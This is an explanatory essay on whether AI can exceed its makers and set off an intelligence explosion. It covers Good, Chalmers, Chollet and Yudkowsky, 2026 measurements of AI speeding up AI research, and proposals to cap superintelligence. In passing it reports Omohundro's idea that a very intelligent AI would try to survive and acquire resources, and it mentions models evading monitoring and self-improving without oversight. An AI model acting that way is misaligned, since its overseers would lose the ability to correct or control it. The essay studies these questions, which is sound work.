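Alexander finds a forerunner in a 1951 lecture by the logician Kurt Gödel, who said that a creator must know every property of his creatures, since they "can't have any others except those he has given them". Gödel was discussing whether people create mathematics, and by his own account the remark does not apply to engineers. He dealt with machines separately, conceding that people cannot predict everything their machines will do, and explained that people build machines from given material and do not create them out of nothing.

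The theorem is sound, but it applies only to makers who meet its conditions, the most important of which is knowing that the creation is truthful. Developers can read every weight in a model they have trained, but they cannot guarantee that everything it asserts will be true. They know that current models sometimes assert falsehoods, so the theorem does not cover those models.

Even an ideal agent can print an exact copy of itself, which ranks equal to it, not below it. Alexander explains that this is not a contradiction because, by a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, such an agent cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so it cannot know that the copy is truthful. A lone creator can therefore make its equal when it cannot fully vouch for what it makes, and the theorem does not rule out making something more intelligent.

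Collaboration is another exception. If two agents each write half of a third and keep their halves secret, neither knows its full code, and the third may outrank both. This exception is limited if a single earlier agent made both of them, since that agent might be able to work out the third's code. AI companies employ many people on each model, but their engineers can generally look at the finished weights, so the failure to guarantee truthfulness is the more realistic exception.

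Alexander's agents have unlimited time and know every logical consequence of what they know. Such an agent would know how to play checkers perfectly as soon as it learned the rules, so no program could beat it by knowing more. Real programmers lose to their programs because they cannot work out those consequences in time. Alexander accepts that a creation ranked below its creator may still run faster and solve problems better.

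## AI that designs AI, and the step to an intelligence explosion

Hawking's examples answer one objection to superintelligence, that nothing can be more intelligent than its maker. An intelligence explosion would also require AI to become better than people at designing AI, and each improvement to then make the next one larger or quicker. The fact that humans evolved from less intelligent apes, or that Einstein was more intelligent than his parents, is not evidence that either will happen.

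### Good's argument

Both claims go back to I. J. Good's 1965 essay. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be a better designer than the people who built it, and could build a machine better than itself. The new machine would be a better designer again, and so on. Good had no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Good argued the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

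If the creator premise were true, people could never build the first machine in this series. Without the premise, the series can start, but Good's argument shows at most that each machine is better than the one before. It gives no reason to think the improvements are large or stay large.

Hawking's premise and conclusion are both weaker than Good's. His argument requires only that AI become better than people at AI design, and he wrote that an intelligence explosion "may" follow.

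Tegmark reprinted the exchange and five other answers four days after Hawking's answers appeared, for an institute that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A more intelligent machine is not automatically dangerous, but Hawking explained in replies to other people how AI could threaten its creators. He compared people facing a superintelligent AI to ants whose hill is about to be flooded by someone who is building a hydroelectric plant and has nothing against ants. He also cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the idea that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Some supporters of AI safety research cared more about the publicity than the argument, and welcomed the session as a sign that their subject had become mainstream.

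### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published what Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls the first comprehensive analysis of the intelligence explosion in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers's argument requires that people build the first human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. A couple can have a child who is cleverer than they are, as Einstein's parents did, but the child's cleverness will not help much with having cleverer children. An AI that is good at designing AI, by contrast, can use that ability directly to design its successor.

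Even with an extendible method, the gains may grow or shrink. Suppose that an AI scores 100 on some scale of ability, that its first successor scores 110, and that each version takes a year to design the next. Let r be the size of each gain divided by the size of the gain before it. After n years the score is

100 + 10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

| r | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
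|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 110 | 360 | 1,967 | 11,919 |
| 1 | 110 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 110 | 145 | 149 | just under 150 |

For all three values of r, every version is more intelligent than the one that designed it, so the creator premise is false throughout the table. But an explosion happens only when r is above 1. When r is 0.8, the score never reaches 150, however long the process runs.

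Improvements can also compound by arriving sooner. Hutter quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AIs do the research, their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The waits add up to

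2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time the speed would be infinite.

This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each needs twice as much as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and a doubling still takes 2 years. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 3 years and the third 4.5. Hutter stresses that speed is not the same as intelligence, since a mind that runs faster may just have the same thoughts sooner. He expects the laws of physics to rule out infinite speed, but thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that computers could change the world enormously before reaching them.

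Chalmers listed several ways the process might fail, which Hutter summarises. Returns might diminish, as in the bottom row of the table. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or designers might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that any small change would make worse. A disaster might interrupt the work, or people might prevent it. Chalmers and Hutter both thought the most likely obstacle was disinclination, meaning that those able to continue would choose not to, though neither thought even this was very likely.

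### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He pointed out that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He did not fully accept the creator premise, because he allowed that AI may one day be more intelligent than any single person. But he wrote that the maker would be "civilization as a whole", with its books, computers, mathematics and countless contributors. A superhuman AI would then be in the same position as a human researcher, able to contribute to a shared effort but not to design its own superior.

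Nearly all of those billions of people lived before computers existed and never tried, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Chollet's point about civilization is harder to answer.

Yudkowsky tried to answer Chollet's argument in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He restated it as a general rule that if civilization works hard on a problem and gets a certain distance, no single agent can get much further alone. Like Hawking, he gave counterexamples. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue broke the rule, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days. He asked what would make designing AI an exception.

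He also cited a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that people combine their thinking badly, because speech carries so little information, and that an AI would not need a thousand times one person's brainpower to beat a thousand people. But Kasparov had grown up with the chess books and teachers of the civilization he was playing. The game shows that one strong player can beat a crowd, but not how well anyone would do without the knowledge the crowd had built up.

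AlphaGo Zero is better evidence, since it used no human games. Still, a plausible answer to Yudkowsky's question is that the program could play millions of games, each with a clear winner, while AI researchers often have to train a large model to find out whether a new idea works. That is slow and expensive, and there is no final score to show whether the model is more intelligent. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this when he guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains by a factor of 1,000 might speed up progress by a factor of only 50.

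Chollet is right that one more mind as good as a human researcher would not set off an intelligence explosion. Hawking's phrase "better than humans at AI design" therefore has to mean better than the research community and its tools, or at least able to add a great deal to what they achieve. Yudkowsky is right that what civilization has achieved so far does not limit what an AI could achieve. An AI also need not work alone, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky settles whether the improvements would compound.

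### Measurements from 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) assessed the company's coding agents, AI programs that plan and carry out programming work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

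OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise may not come from better agents. When asked about a hypothetical trade, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. But people still choose the tasks, and the agents fail at more than half of them in both time bands, so they have not reached the point Hawking described, where AI becomes better than humans at designing AI.

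The most direct study of whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Its estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot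 check much of this.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress counts as a dramatic acceleration if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already reached that threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

That is a big assumption. If the pace doubles once and then holds steady, progress follows the middle row of the table, with bigger steps. For r to stay above 1, AI's contribution must keep growing faster than the research gets harder. METR looked for signs that it would not keep up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

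Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined the compounding claim most carefully. He asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power, and divides the feedback loop into three links:

better AI → more research labour → more total research effort → better AI.

He now thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he did before. The next link, from labour to research effort, is the doubtful one, because extra labour is of little use if researchers must wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme form of this worry. Limited computing power could still cap progress at several times today's pace. The link from research effort to better AI seems a little stronger to him than before. Overall, he thinks an intelligence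 explosion is more likely than he used to, but writes that "It could still go either way."

OpenAI has also published figures on how well its models predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token),

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it ½ has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

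The change is striking, but bigger training runs could produce it without any help from AI researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Klainerman, a mathematician, remains sceptical of the idea. He accepts that some AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own software and keeps changes that do well on programming tests, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he compares this to work in chemistry, where researchers can make many components of a living cell but cannot get them to sustain one another. A self-improving AI would likewise have to keep all its parts improving together,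 without people to redesign it. None of the 2026 measurements shows such a process, since people direct the research in every case.

He is less persuasive when he argues that optimisation cannot produce new concepts. He asks what loss function (the quantity that training minimises) would lead a machine to discover calculus or evolution. But natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not such discoveries, and it still produced the people who made them.

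### How far AI should be allowed to go

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman addressed a question much like the Reddit user's second one, about where to draw the line. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

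Unlike the user, Altman and Brockman accept that AI will exceed human intelligence, but they want to limit by how much. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they would allow looser limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match people's, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

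They are proposing a cap on M − H, the gap between machines and humans in the notation used earlier for Hawking's comparison with snails. Enforcing a cap would require a scale of intelligence, which Hawking never supplied. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity as a common measure. Its advantage is that it is a single number companies already track. But it compares models with other models, so somebody would have to decide which score corresponds to which margin over people. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

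Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, such as solving science problems or writing code.

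*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives his examples, which compare loss with an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is the weaker model.

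Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by changing how they train a model or format the test, which would change their results. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit would not apply and which he thinks could be more dangerous. He prefers to combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to Hawking's threshold but hard to measure, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for a single company shows.
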